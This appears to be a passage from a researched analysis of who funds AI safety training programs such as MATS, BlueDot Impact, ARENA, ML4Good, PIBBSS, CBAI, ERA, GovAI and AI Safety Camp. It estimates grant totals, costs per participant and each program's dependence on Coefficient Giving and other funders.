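MATS Research's tax return doesn't cover the whole program. AI Safety Support received $3,091,176 from Coefficient Giving for MATS in 2024, which is more than MATS Research spent. MATS Research reported no grants to individuals, so AI Safety Support may have paid the fellows' stipends. If AI Safety Support spent all of that money in 2024, the program cost about $6.0 million, and Coefficient Giving's share rises to about 97 percent.

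The return shows how MATS Research used its own part of the money. It spent $1.28 million, or 44 percent, on staff pay and benefits, and $1.0 million on "program specific expenses," which the return doesn't break down further. By activity, it spent $1.19 million on the fellowship, $1.02 million on programs and events for alumni, and $0.71 million on management. The alumni figure is surprisingly large. It may include fellows who continued their research after the main program, since Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* describes funding for that kind of work in the same year.

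MATS's donation list gives its income for 2025 but not its spending, so the same calculation isn't possible for that year. MATS received $20.9 million in cash, seven times what MATS Research had spent in 2024. Much of the 2025 money was presumably for later cohorts.

### What does a fellow cost?

MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years by the time it advertised its summer 2026 program. Dividing the grants recorded up to the end of 2024 by that number gives about $44,000 per fellow. This is probably too low because 2025 money must have paid for some of those fellows. Adding all the cash from 2025 gives about $90,000, which is probably too high because MATS was still holding money for future cohorts. The average cost to donors was likely between the two.

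The benefits MATS advertises account for only part of this. In summer 2026, each fellow was to receive a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. MATS has since raised both.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Stipend and full computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | About $30,000 |
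| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $8,000 a month | Up to about $40,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month | Up to about $62,000 |

Computing accounts for most of the increase. A technical fellow's computing budget in winter 2027 could reach about $44,000, compared with $12,000 the summer before. These are limits, so actual spending may be lower, and donated credits could cover some of it.

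MATS also provides housing, meals, travel and a research manager for each fellow. It has further costs for offices, selection, other staff, and support for fellows who continue after the main program. These costs would explain most of the difference between the $27,000 in direct benefits and an average cost of $44,000 or more.

MATS's total costs are rising faster than its cost per place because it is also running more cohorts. It ran its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three cohorts a year. Under the winter 2027 terms, advertised with a September 2026 deadline, it will also spend more on each technical fellow. This growth helps explain why a two-year award worth $11.8 million a year could be reasonable for a charity that spent $2.9 million in 2024.

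### Grants to alumni

The tables leave out the LTFF's grants to former MATS participants. The five from the third quarter of 2023 averaged about $27,000. Adding them to the 2023 total would lower Coefficient Giving's share from 92 to 90 percent, and counting all such grants could lower it further.

The LTFF was short of money at the time. Bergal and colleagues reported reserves of $992,871 in July 2023, after the fund had spent about $1 million a month for three months. It had raised its standards at the end of 2022, and would have turned down 28 percent of its earlier grants that year under the new ones. About 40 percent of the grants that met the new standards were on hold until the fund could raise more money. A fellow who finished MATS that summer could have had to wait for funding even if the LTFF wanted to support their project.

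In October 2024, Coefficient Giving granted AI Safety Support $709,567 so that up to ten MATS mentors and scholars could continue their work. That is at least about $71,000 per person, well over twice the average of the five LTFF grants. The researchers' work after MATS then depended on the same funder that had paid for most of the fellowship.

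## Who has paid for introductory courses and technical bootcamps?

Coefficient Giving is the only recorded funder of BlueDot Impact, ARENA and ML4Good. Between 2022 and mid-2025, it awarded $32.1 million to BlueDot, $1.9 million to ARENA and $1.3 million to ML4Good, a network that runs short bootcamps in several countries. MATS, by contrast, also has several small donors in the records.

That figure may be far too high for BlueDot Impact, whose *About us* page gives a total of $71 million raised, more than twice the total in the grant lists.

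### BlueDot Impact

All five of BlueDot's recorded grants were for general support.

| Date | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 2022 | $2,009,000 | Not listed |
| Jun 2023 | $388,890 (£300,000) | Not listed |
| Jul 2023 | $1,542,364 (£1,220,321) | Not listed |
| Aug 2024 | $2,468,511 (originally $4,977,548) | Two years |
| Jun 2025 | $25,649,888 | Three years |
| Total | $32,058,653 | |

The first grant is easy to miss because Good Ventures lists it under building the effective altruism community, while the later ones come under global catastrophic risks. It is unclear who received the money. The British company BlueDot Impact Ltd dates only from June 27, 2023, according to Companies House's *Filing history for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*, so another legal entity must have held the 2022 grant. According to BlueDot Impact's launch announcement, the founders had run several rounds of an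 AI safety course before they launched BlueDot. Any grants for those rounds would be under another name.

BlueDot Impact received two separate general support grants in the summer of 2023, a month apart. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists £300,000 in June, and Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (July 2023)* (2023) describes the larger grant as following it.

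Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) originally listed the August 2024 grant as £3,867,018, or about $4,977,548, over two years. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) now lists $2,468,511, just under half the original amount. It notes that the amount changed in February 2025 but gives no reason. Perhaps Coefficient Giving canceled the second year because it was already planning the much larger grant that followed in June. The remaining money would then cover one year, although the entry still lists two.

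The next table spreads each grant evenly over its term. Grants with no listed term are assumed to have lasted until the following year's award. The ranges cover both readings of the August 2024 grant.

| Year | Coefficient Giving's money | People trained, according to BlueDot |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from June) | $1.2 million | 400 |
| 2023 | $1.8 million | 900 |
| 2024 | $1.5–2.0 million | 3,500 |
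| 2025 | $6.2–6.4 million | Not listed |
| 2026 | $8.5–9.3 million | Not listed |

On these assumptions, Coefficient Giving paid about $2,000 for each person BlueDot trained in 2023 and between $420 and $570 in 2024. The cost per person can fall as an online course grows because the teaching material costs the same to write for 900 students as for 3,500. Funding has since grown much faster than the number of students. BlueDot says it has trained just over 10,000 people in total, which leaves a little over 5,000 for 2025 and 2026 together.

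The June 2025 grant alone is worth $8.5 million a year, or about $430,000 for each of BlueDot's 20 staff, so much of it probably goes to costs other than pay. BlueDot now runs in-person programs in San Francisco and makes its own grants.

Calculating the share of BlueDot's budget that the grants cover would require its spending, which its website doesn't give. An archived copy of its Companies House filing history ends in November 2023, before the company's first accounts were due. The only other figures to compare with the grants are the amounts BlueDot says it has raised.

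Those statements closely match the grant list up to 2025. BlueDot reports raising $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, close to the original August 2024 award and the June 2025 award. It therefore seems to count a multi-year grant in full in the year of the award, and to have kept the original figure for 2024.

In a job advertisement, PCDN's *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, BlueDot told applicants that it had raised $10 million from Open Philanthropy and planned to raise at least $25 million more. The awards up to 2024 total $8.9 million using the original August 2024 figure, so either BlueDot rounded up by $1.1 million or the table is missing a grant. A recruiter's advertisement, Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead*, gives BlueDot's funding as $35 million. The June 2025 award brings the $8.9 million to $34.6 million, so if the recruiter's figure is right, almost everything BlueDot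 had raised by then came from Coefficient Giving.

No listed grant matches the increase from $35 million to $71 million. BlueDot doesn't date the increase, but it most likely happened in 2026, because BlueDot's figures for 2024 and 2025 can't include another $36 million. The money could be another Coefficient Giving award that hasn't been listed yet. There was a similar but much smaller gap in the listings for Coefficient Giving's 2025 payments to MATS. The money could equally have come from new donors.

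Coefficient Giving has supplied nearly all of BlueDot's $71 million in funding if it gave the extra $36 million. If it gave none of that, its share is between 45 and 49 percent, depending on the amount used for August 2024.

### ARENA

ARENA's full name is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, and its grants appear under both names as well as those of two other organizations.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
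|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | ARENA | $18,800 |
| May 2023 | Conjecture | $223,569 |
| Probably May 2023 | AI Safety Support | $146,165 |
| Nov 2023 | ARENA | $127,350 (£100,000) |
| Jul 2024 | ARENA | $318,272 (£245,895) |
| Jan 2025 | ARENA | $1,037,061 (£845,790) |
| Total | | $1,871,217 |

Much of ARENA's early funding went to Conjecture and to AI Safety Support, which also received money for MATS. Open Philanthropy lists the Conjecture grant as one of a pair and explains that the company would host the program. It lists the other grant separately, with a reference to Conjecture. Neither entry includes a date, but Longterm Wiki dates the Conjecture grant to May 2023.

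A reader could easily overlook the two grants for ARENA from May 2023, which were worth $369,734, or 20 percent of the total. Most of Open Philanthropy's entries mention the previous grant to the same recipient, so a reader can start with the newest and work backward. For ARENA, that trail runs from January 2025 to July 2024, then to November 2023 and February 2023, skipping the May grants. The entries since November 2023 name ARENA itself as the recipient and don't show which legal body holds its money.

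Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* (2025) originally listed the latest grant as £817,200, or about $1,000,000, but the version at Good Ventures, updated in May 2025, adds £28,590.

ARENA judges its cohorts by the quality of participants, the skills they gain, their ties to the field and their progress toward jobs, but not by cost, so the grants have to serve as a rough guide to spending per participant. Its fifth cohort had 28 in-person participants, and its sixth, which ran for five weeks from September 1, 2025, had 27. If the January 2025 grant paid for only those two cohorts, it came to about $18,900 per participant. If it also paid for a third cohort of similar size, the figure falls to about $12,600. Both figures are far above the cost of a place on a BlueDot course and well below the $44,000 or more that donors have paid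 for each MATS fellow.

Coefficient Giving may also support ARENA indirectly. The sixth cohort met at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), and Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) lists £1,268,000 for that office. If LISA charges ARENA the full cost of its space, ARENA's own grants already include the rent. If LISA charges less, part of the LISA grant is paying for ARENA, and the table understates how much ARENA receives from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's recorded share would be the same in either case, since it is the source of both grants.

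### ML4Good

According to ML4Good, the network began in France in 2022 as a project of the group EffiSciences and has since run bootcamps in Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Colombia. Local organizations received the first recorded grants.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or early 2024 | Dandelion Labs | $104,803 (£82,300) | Two bootcamps run by ML4Good UK |
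| May 2024 | Effective Altruism Germany | $57,000 (€53,000) | One 10-day bootcamp |
| Jan 2025 | ML4Good | $140,382 (£114,504) | In-person bootcamps |
| Jun 2025 | ML4Good | $954,911 (£709,496) | In-person bootcamps, two years |
| Total | | $1,257,096 | |

Open Philanthropy's entry for the British grant has no date. Its focus area has a name that the funder was using in mid-2023 and had replaced by May 2024, so the grant was probably made between those dates. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Germany — ML4Good Bootcamp (2024)* (2024) mentions earlier support from June 2023, which may have paid for a previous German bootcamp. If so, the total is slightly too low.

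The local grants came to about $52,000 for each British bootcamp and $57,000 for the German one. At those prices, the June 2025 grant, which Good Ventures lists as covering two years, would pay for about 17 bootcamps. The real number is probably lower because ML4Good now also has to pay to coordinate the network. The smaller grant in Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (2025) would have covered two or three.

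No grant in the table is specifically for the branches in France, Switzerland, Brazil or Colombia. The two 2025 grants went to ML4Good as a whole and may have paid for bootcamps in any of these countries. The French bootcamps in 2022 came before the earliest grant in the table, so the table doesn't show who paid for them. Another funder may well have paid, in which case Coefficient Giving's true share of ML4Good's funding over its whole history is below 100 percent.

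### Do students pay?

BlueDot Impact's current courses are free. A typical one, *Technical AI Safety*, involves 30 hours of work in small online groups and lists no charge. BlueDot's in-person programs cost it more. It covers flights, housing and food for an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco that starts in February 2027. It also pays people to lead discussions, and offers its normal rate to experienced facilitators who run an official course in their own city (BlueDot Impact, 2026). Because BlueDot pays facilitators but doesn't charge students, enrolling more students raises its costs without adding income.

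ARENA covers its participants' expenses. ML4Good provides teaching, meals and accommodation for free. In its notice for the Colombian bootcamp, it asks participants to pay for their own travel but offers help to those who can't afford it. This reduces ML4Good's costs but doesn't provide it with income.

All three therefore probably earn nothing from student fees. Any income from services, such as training for companies or governments, would appear only in their accounts.

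In theory, fees could raise a significant amount for BlueDot's online courses. If each of the 3,500 people it trained in 2024 had paid $100, BlueDot would have collected $350,000, or 18 to 24 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave it for that year, though some people would not have enrolled at that price. The same fee from 27 people at ARENA would raise $2,700, less than the cost of a single place.

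### Could the lists be missing other funders?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 and 2026 lists have no entry for BlueDot or ARENA, and its 2026 list has none for ML4Good. None of the four organizations that held money for ARENA or ML4Good appears as a receiving charity in 2026 either. The nearest match is an award of $145,000 unconditional and $53,000 conditional to the French Center for AI Safety, but it is for general support and doesn't mention ML4Good.

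SFF's main table might omit applicants who received a speculation grant but no final recommendation, so an applicant's absence from the table doesn't rule out a speculation grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's unreported grants are another possible gap in the records.

Small grants like these would hardly change the results. An average LTFF grant, a little over $40,000, would lower Coefficient Giving's share of recorded funding to 98 percent for ARENA and 97 percent for ML4Good. A $100,000 speculation grant would lower those shares to 95 and 93 percent. Its share for BlueDot would stay above 99 percent in both cases. Coefficient Giving's share would fall below 90 percent only if the missing grants totaled about $140,000 for ML4Good, $208,000 for ARENA or $3.6 million for BlueDot.

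### Did dependence on one funder change in 2025 and 2026?

All three programs received their largest grants in the first half of 2025.

| Program | All recorded grants | Awarded January–June 2025 | Portion of the total | Latest grant probably ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | $32.1 million | $25.6 million | 80% | Mid-2028 |
| ARENA | $1.9 million | $1.0 million | 55% | Term not listed |
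| ML4Good | $1.3 million | $1.1 million | 87% | Mid-2027 |

The recorded shares were already 100 percent and couldn't rise, but the amount each program would have to find elsewhere if Coefficient Giving stopped paying did change. Replacing its support for BlueDot would have cost another donor about $2 million a year in 2024 and at least $8.5 million by 2026.

Longer grants give some protection against a sudden loss of funding. Good Ventures dates the latest BlueDot and ML4Good grants to June 2025. If the money started soon after the award, BlueDot has about three years of support and ML4Good about two. ARENA is less protected because its January 2025 grant has no listed term and, at the cost per participant worked out above, would cover two or three cohorts. The table doesn't show who would pay for later cohorts.

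BlueDot is the only one of the three with evidence of new funding in 2026. If the unexplained $36 million came from other donors, BlueDot went from relying almost entirely on Coefficient Giving to getting about half its funding elsewhere, a much larger change than any in the records for MATS. If the money came from Coefficient Giving, BlueDot's dependence stayed about the same while the amount it received from that funder doubled.

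## Who has paid for the smaller research and policy fellowships?

Coefficient Giving supplied at least three quarters of the recorded money, not counting matching pledges, for four programs: PIBBSS, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), and ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England. CBAI supports student groups at Harvard and MIT and runs a summer research fellowship. Coefficient Giving has also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in US government offices. AI Safety Camp has no recorded grant from Coefficient Giving.

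| Program | Coefficient Giving | LTFF | Tallinn, unconditional | Moskovitz, through SFF | Tallinn's pledges | Largest share without pledges | Same funder's share with pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2019–2026 | – | $211,500 | $310,000 | $137,000 | $138,000 | Tallinn, 47% | 56% |
| PIBBSS, 2022–2026 | $1,925,290 | $280,200 | $288,000 | – | $1,476,000 | Coefficient Giving, 77% | 49% |
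| CBAI, to 2026 | $3,833,439 | – | $340,000 | $156,000 | – | Coefficient Giving, 89% | 89% |
| ERA, 2023–2025 | $3,999,506 | – | – | – | – | Coefficient Giving, 100% | 100% |
| GovAI, 2025 only | $3,436,820 | – | $60,000 | – | $696,000 | Coefficient Giving, 98% | 82% |
| Horizon | Funder, amount not included | – | – | – | – | Not calculated | Not calculated |

The 2026 figures assume that the first amount in a shared Survival and Flourishing Fund entry is Tallinn's. This is almost certainly right, because every matching pledge in a shared entry is attached to the first amount, and many entries that list only Tallinn also include pledges.

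### AI Safety Camp

The Long-Term Future Fund was the camp's first recorded funder. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists $25,000 for the camp, and Habryka (2019) lists another $29,000 that November. Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organizers, wrote in a Manifund comment that the fund gave $85,000 in 2021. Bergal and colleagues list $72,500 for participants' stipends in December 2022, under Ellen's name instead of the camp's.

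Ellen also mentions $35,000 from "SFP" in 2021, but no row in SFF's table matches it. Tallinn's share of the unconditional money would be 50 percent if he provided this $35,000 and 45 percent if he didn't. The table also leaves out three LTFF grants from 2022, worth $34,000 in total, to people working on projects from the camp.

In 2023, the camp nearly ran out of money. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising post from around early 2024, the organizers froze $255,000 of FTX money in case they had to return it after the exchange's collapse. They had $99,000 left from SFF, but could only spend it on stipends. SFF's table lists only one earlier grant to the camp, $130,000 in 2021, so either most of that grant was still unspent or the table is missing an award. There was no money for salaries, so the operations coordinator left, and the two remaining organizers ran the ninth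 edition, with 150 participants, as volunteers.

Having two institutional funders gave the camp limited protection because, the organizers wrote, one person had evaluated their last applications to both SFF and the LTFF. When they asked him about the new edition, he replied that he was too busy to evaluate it but probably wasn't very interested in most of its projects. He was also not very interested in the camp's work on stopping the development of uncontrollable AI.

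The organizers explained in the comments why Coefficient Giving had not funded them. They had not applied to its regular programs, which they thought favored university courses and groups that select "highly talented" young people. In early 2023 they sent one brief application for money to replace the frozen FTX funds, but Coefficient Giving turned it down. Ellen thought that public criticism of the funder for supporting AI companies had also hurt their chances. They were planning to apply again, but there is no sign that this led to a grant.

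Coefficient Giving has, however, funded work that began at the camp. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, a 2025 fundraising post, lists $1.4 million in later grants to projects that participants started there, more than twice the unconditional money recorded for the camp itself. About half of the later grant money came from SFF, and $200,000 came from Coefficient Giving for a project on policy proposals for high-risk AI.

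Individual donors have also helped fund the camp, partly through Manifund. The table leaves out their gifts, so Tallinn's true share is lower than 47 percent. These donors mattered most in 2023 and 2024, years for which the four funders have no dated awards to the camp. The organizers wrote in 2025 that they couldn't continue without private donors.

A small amount of money makes a large difference to such a cheap program. For the eleventh edition, the organizers estimated that they needed to raise:

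- $40,000 to run 25 projects with two organizers;
- $70,000 to run 35 projects with three organizers;
- $300,000 to run 40 projects and pay stipends to participants who needed them.

The most expensive version of the camp would support more than 150 people for three months, at about $2,000 each. Donors have paid $44,000 or more for each MATS fellow. The camp is cheap because it meets online and participants can keep their jobs or continue their degrees.

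Tallinn's unconditional $90,000 in 2025 would have covered the second version but not the third. Collecting his whole $110,000 pledge as well would have brought the camp's total to $310,000, including $110,000 from other donors, which was enough for the third version. Whether participants received stipends could therefore depend on the pledge.

Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, became the camp's largest recorded donor in 2026. He gave $137,000 through SFF, or 60 percent of that year's unconditional money. The camp still had no recorded grant from Coefficient Giving itself.

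### PIBBSS

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy to work on AI safety for about three months. Its early grants came from three funders, none of which dominated.

The LTFF gave $180,200 in June 2022 so that PIBBSS could take more fellows than planned and run a local residency. Some other source presumably paid for the fellows in the original plan, but the grant lists don't show who. In March 2023, the LTFF gave another $100,000 for six additional fellows, or about $16,700 each. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $239,000 that month, and Tallinn gave $186,000 later in the year. Coefficient Giving's share of these 2023 grants was 46 percent.

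The balance of funding changed in 2025. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three grants from Coefficient Giving totaling $1,686,290, seven times its 2023 award. Principles of Intelligence describes a summer cohort of about 20 fellows, so the grants come to about $84,000 per fellow if they paid for only one cohort. That is five times what the LTFF paid for each additional fellow in 2023. Adding a few fellows costs less per person than running the whole program, but the difference is large enough that the 2025 grants may also cover later cohorts.

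Nearly all of Tallinn's 2025 award was a pledge. Coefficient Giving supplied 99 percent of that year's recorded money if the pledge is excluded, and 62 percent if it is counted in full. In 2026, Tallinn offered $82,000 unconditionally and another $482,000 as a pledge.

The large pledges partly reflect PIBBSS's own choice. Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can ask to receive some or all of their money as a matching pledge. In the 2025 round, SFF rated applicants who did so higher, because its software also counted the effect of the outside money they would have to raise. An applicant confident of raising that money had good reason to choose a pledge. A matching pledge is therefore weaker evidence of Tallinn's support than an unconditional grant of the same size.

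Without the pledges, Coefficient Giving's share over the whole period is 77 percent, Tallinn's is 12 percent and the LTFF's is 11 percent. With the pledges counted in full, the shares are 49, 44 and 7 percent, respectively.

The second set of figures is incomplete, because PIBBSS has to raise outside money to collect a pledge. If it received one dollar of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar, collecting both pledges would require $1,476,000 from other donors. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 35 percent if it gave none of that money and would be 62 percent if it gave all of it. PIBBSS could therefore still have the same two main funders, even if the pledges were intended to bring in more donors. These figures assume that the outside money is not already in the table.

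PIBBSS also names the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funders. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS* lists about $51,000 in funding through Manifund. If that figure is right, Coefficient Giving's share, excluding the pledges, falls by only one percentage point, to 76 percent.

PIBBSS has continued to grow, and its first winter cohort runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027 with all costs covered, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*.

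### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

Coefficient Giving has awarded CBAI about $3.8 million, mostly for work other than the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship* lists $350,000 for that program, about 9 percent of the total.

About 69 percent of the money was specifically for student groups and outreach at Harvard and MIT. The largest award was $1,170,000 for the running costs of a group at each university, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups* (2024). The MIT group had already received $612,470, listed in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — General Support for MIT AI Alignment* (2023), and another $143,751 from Open Philanthropy for office space. For Harvard, Open Philanthropy gave $550,000 for education and outreach and $151,678 for an office.

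The other grants supported a mixture of training and organizing:

- $387,741 for outreach and education, including the student groups, in Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*;
- $284,629 from Open Philanthropy for bootcamps and a student research program;
- $183,170 for three workshops for organizers of university groups, including $78,000 in Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Research and Governance Workshop 2024*, with $66,950 and $38,220 for the other two.

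The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative seems to have had three separate funders. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a summary of US tax returns for 2023 and 2024, lists $2,399,420 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $975,986 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and $151,678 from the Good Ventures Foundation.

Nearly all of this money has already been counted. The Good Ventures payment equals the grant for the Harvard office. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's total exactly equals the sum of the $1,170,000, $612,470, $550,000 and $66,950 grants. The remaining grants from before 2025 add up to within $43,645 of the Action Fund's total.

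SFF's first listed award to CBAI came in 2026, with $340,000 from Tallinn and $156,000 from Moskovitz for general support. This reduced Coefficient Giving's share of CBAI's recorded funding to 89 percent.

Coefficient Giving's share of funding for the fellowship alone is much less certain. If CBAI spent none of the SFF money on the fellowship, Coefficient Giving supplied all the money recorded specifically for it. The fellowship may therefore have only one funder, even though CBAI has more. If CBAI spent all $496,000 of the SFF money on the fellowship, Coefficient Giving's share was 41 percent. Counting student research funded by the earlier mixed grants could raise that share.

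### The ERA fellowship

ERA's funding is easier to trace because all its recorded grants are for fellowships, except part of the latest one. Coefficient Giving is ERA's only recorded funder, and SFF has no entry for ERA.

Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* lists a grant of £661,720 ($822,620) awarded in January 2023. It also mentions support in March 2022, when the fellowship had a different name, so the $4.0 million in the table leaves out at least one earlier grant. ERA received another grant in April 2024 and a much larger one in 2025.

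The 2024 grant has a currency conversion error. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* lists it as £809,000, or about $832,814, which is only $1.03 per pound. The 2023 and 2025 entries use rates of about $1.24 and $1.25. At a similar rate, £809,000 would be about $1.0 million, and $832,814 would be about £670,000. The funder may have updated one amount but not the other. If the amount in pounds is correct, ERA's total is about $4.2 million. Coefficient Giving's share is 100 percent whichever amount is correct.

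Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* lists £1,876,458, or $2,344,072, for two fellowship programs and a conference on technical AI governance. That is almost seven times what Coefficient Giving gave specifically for CBAI's fellowship that year. ERA and CBAI have received similar totals from the funder, but nearly all of ERA's money was for fellowships, while most of CBAI's was for student groups.

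C2D3's *ERA* advertises a ten-week ERA fellowship from July 6 to September 11, 2026, with all costs covered. The 2025 grant was meant to support two programs, and this fellowship may be one of them.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI received two grants from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) in February 2025, one of $2,995,207 for general support and one of $441,613 for "AI Governance Field-building". The second is more likely to have paid for fellowships, because field-building usually means bringing new people into an area of work, but it could also have paid for conferences, courses or career advice.

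Coefficient Giving probably gave the fellowships between $441,613 and nearly eight times that amount. The lower figure is the entire field-building grant with none of the general support, and the higher figure is both grants in full. The grant titles don't contain enough information to narrow that range.

Knowing the fellowships' total cost would help, but two honest budgets for the same fellowship could differ a great deal depending on how GovAI divided shared expenses. If a researcher spends four days a week writing papers and one day supervising fellows, one accountant might assign the whole salary to research, and another might assign a fifth of it to the fellowship. GovAI would also have to decide how to divide the costs of the office, the director's salary and the people who manage applications.

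A grant for a named project may not show who made that project possible. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Caleb Parikh, a manager at the LTFF, explained why when assessing a workshop grant to Conjecture. An organization has an incentive to request money for its most appealing project. Once a donor funds that project, the organization can spend the money it would have used there on something else, so the donor has in effect paid for the other work. Partly for this reason, Parikh treated the grant as only about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been.

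Similarly, a grant for GovAI's fellowships might in effect pay for another researcher, unless GovAI would have canceled the fellowships without it.

Some grants to GovAI clearly don't belong in a fellowship total. For example, the LTFF gave it $401,537 in April 2022 for salaries and overheads in a new academic group. A search for GovAI would find this grant, but it supported research staff. Any fellows who later worked with the group benefited indirectly, but counting the whole grant as fellowship funding would still be misleading.

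Tallinn's support for GovAI through SFF has varied widely. He gave $844,000 across two rounds in 2021, $121,000 in 2023, $60,000 unconditionally in 2025 and $552,000 in 2026. He also pledged $696,000 with the 2025 award and $274,000 with the 2026 award. All the awards since GovAI left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were for general support, so the changes don't show whether its fellowships gained or lost money.

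A main funder can also help a program collect money from another donor. The 2025 pledge required GovAI to raise $2,784,000 elsewhere. One more general support grant as large as Coefficient Giving's would have met that requirement if GovAI had received it during the matching period. Tallinn would then have been a larger second funder, but only because Coefficient Giving had given so much.

### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

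Horizon's fellows work in US congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Coefficient Giving has been an important funder. SFF's table has no entry for Horizon.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, earlier ran a similar fellowship. It lists placements in a Senate subcommittee on space and science, a policy office at the Department of Defense, and the Department of Health and Human Services. Other fellows went to think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The program covered biosecurity as well as AI, so its full cost wouldn't belong in a total for AI safety training.

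Horizon's placements became controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in government through Horizon. Congress was then considering how to regulate AI, and critics worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention toward catastrophic future risks and away from the harms AI was already causing. Horizon says it is nonpartisan and doesn't direct the work its fellows do for their host offices.

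Grant lists can help with only part of this dispute, because they can show that a donor paid Horizon but not what a fellow advised or whether an office followed the advice. They also list Horizon as the recipient, so a search for a Senate office or federal agency wouldn't find these grants. A list of placements, like the one for the earlier fellowship, lets readers connect the grants to the offices and agencies where fellows worked.

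The critics' concern also differs from the one about a research fellowship's budget because it would apply to Horizon's placements even if Horizon had several other donors. A funder that supplied only half of Horizon's money could still help pay every fellow in Congress.

### Why do some programs have several funders?

Program size explains part of the difference. An $85,000 grant from the LTFF could cover a large part of AI Safety Camp's costs for a year, so a small funder can be one of the camp's main supporters. The same grant would equal only about 4 percent of ERA's 2025 award. ERA would need many small funders to replace Coefficient Giving, each with its own application and deadlines.

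In 2023, PIBBSS had three funders that gave roughly similar amounts, including $239,000 from Coefficient Giving. It came to depend on one of them in 2025 because that funder's grant grew so much. A program can therefore become more dependent on its largest funder without losing any of the others.

The kind of work a program does also seems to affect who funds it. AI Safety Camp accepts people whom more selective programs might reject, and some of its projects aim to stop or pause AI development. Its organizers believed this approach didn't fit Coefficient Giving's programs. ERA and CBAI run fellowships in university cities, and CBAI works with students at Harvard and MIT, so they are closer to what the organizers thought Coefficient Giving wanted.

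SFF's evaluators also had different preferences. In 2025, the Main Track evaluators, who had supported MATS, recommended nothing for GovAI and only $12,000 for PIBBSS. Like AI Safety Camp, the program depended on the Freedom Track, which accounted for 99 percent of the amount recommended for PIBBSS. Having separate groups of evaluators may therefore have helped programs that would have received little from a single group.

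Another explanation is that large grants discourage smaller ones. If Coefficient Giving has already covered a fellowship's costs, SFF's evaluators may see little benefit in giving it more, and the fellowship may decide that another application isn't worth the time. ERA could lack an SFF award because SFF rejected it, because it never applied, or because it applied and received only an early speculation grant.

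AI Safety Camp has had to run without a large grant, and its organizers worked without pay, despite past support from SFF, the LTFF, FTX and private donors. ERA had a single funder, Coefficient Giving, which gave it a larger grant each time. This made ERA's funding more secure than the camp's while the grants continued, but ERA would have to replace all its recorded funding if Coefficient Giving withdrew.

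## What did the FTX Future Fund pay for, and who replaced it?

The FTX Future Fund awarded $840,000 to three AI safety training programs in 2022. That was about 10 percent of the year's recorded grants to the six programs whose funding can be compared. Four more awards went partly to training, and counting them in full raises the total to $1.37 million and the share to 15 percent. No single funder took over these programs after FTX collapsed in November.

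### The grants

The fund's archived lists contain seven awards to programs, or to people and groups whose work included training.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $490,000 | Summer course for up to 100 students | Yes |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries, and costs of a physical camp | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Summer Residency Program | $60,000 | Six weeks in Berkeley | Yes |
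| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Coaching, events and research training | Partly |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Promoting research on AI safety and other global problems to French students and academics | Partly |
| Siddharth Hiregowdara | $100,000 | Introductory materials on AI safety | Partly |
| Apart Research | $95,000 | A new organization to share research ideas and bring people into the field | Partly |

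The Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, a course mostly for undergraduates. Thomas Woodside, the project manager, later wrote that it lasted ten weeks instead of the planned nine and ended with an optional project.

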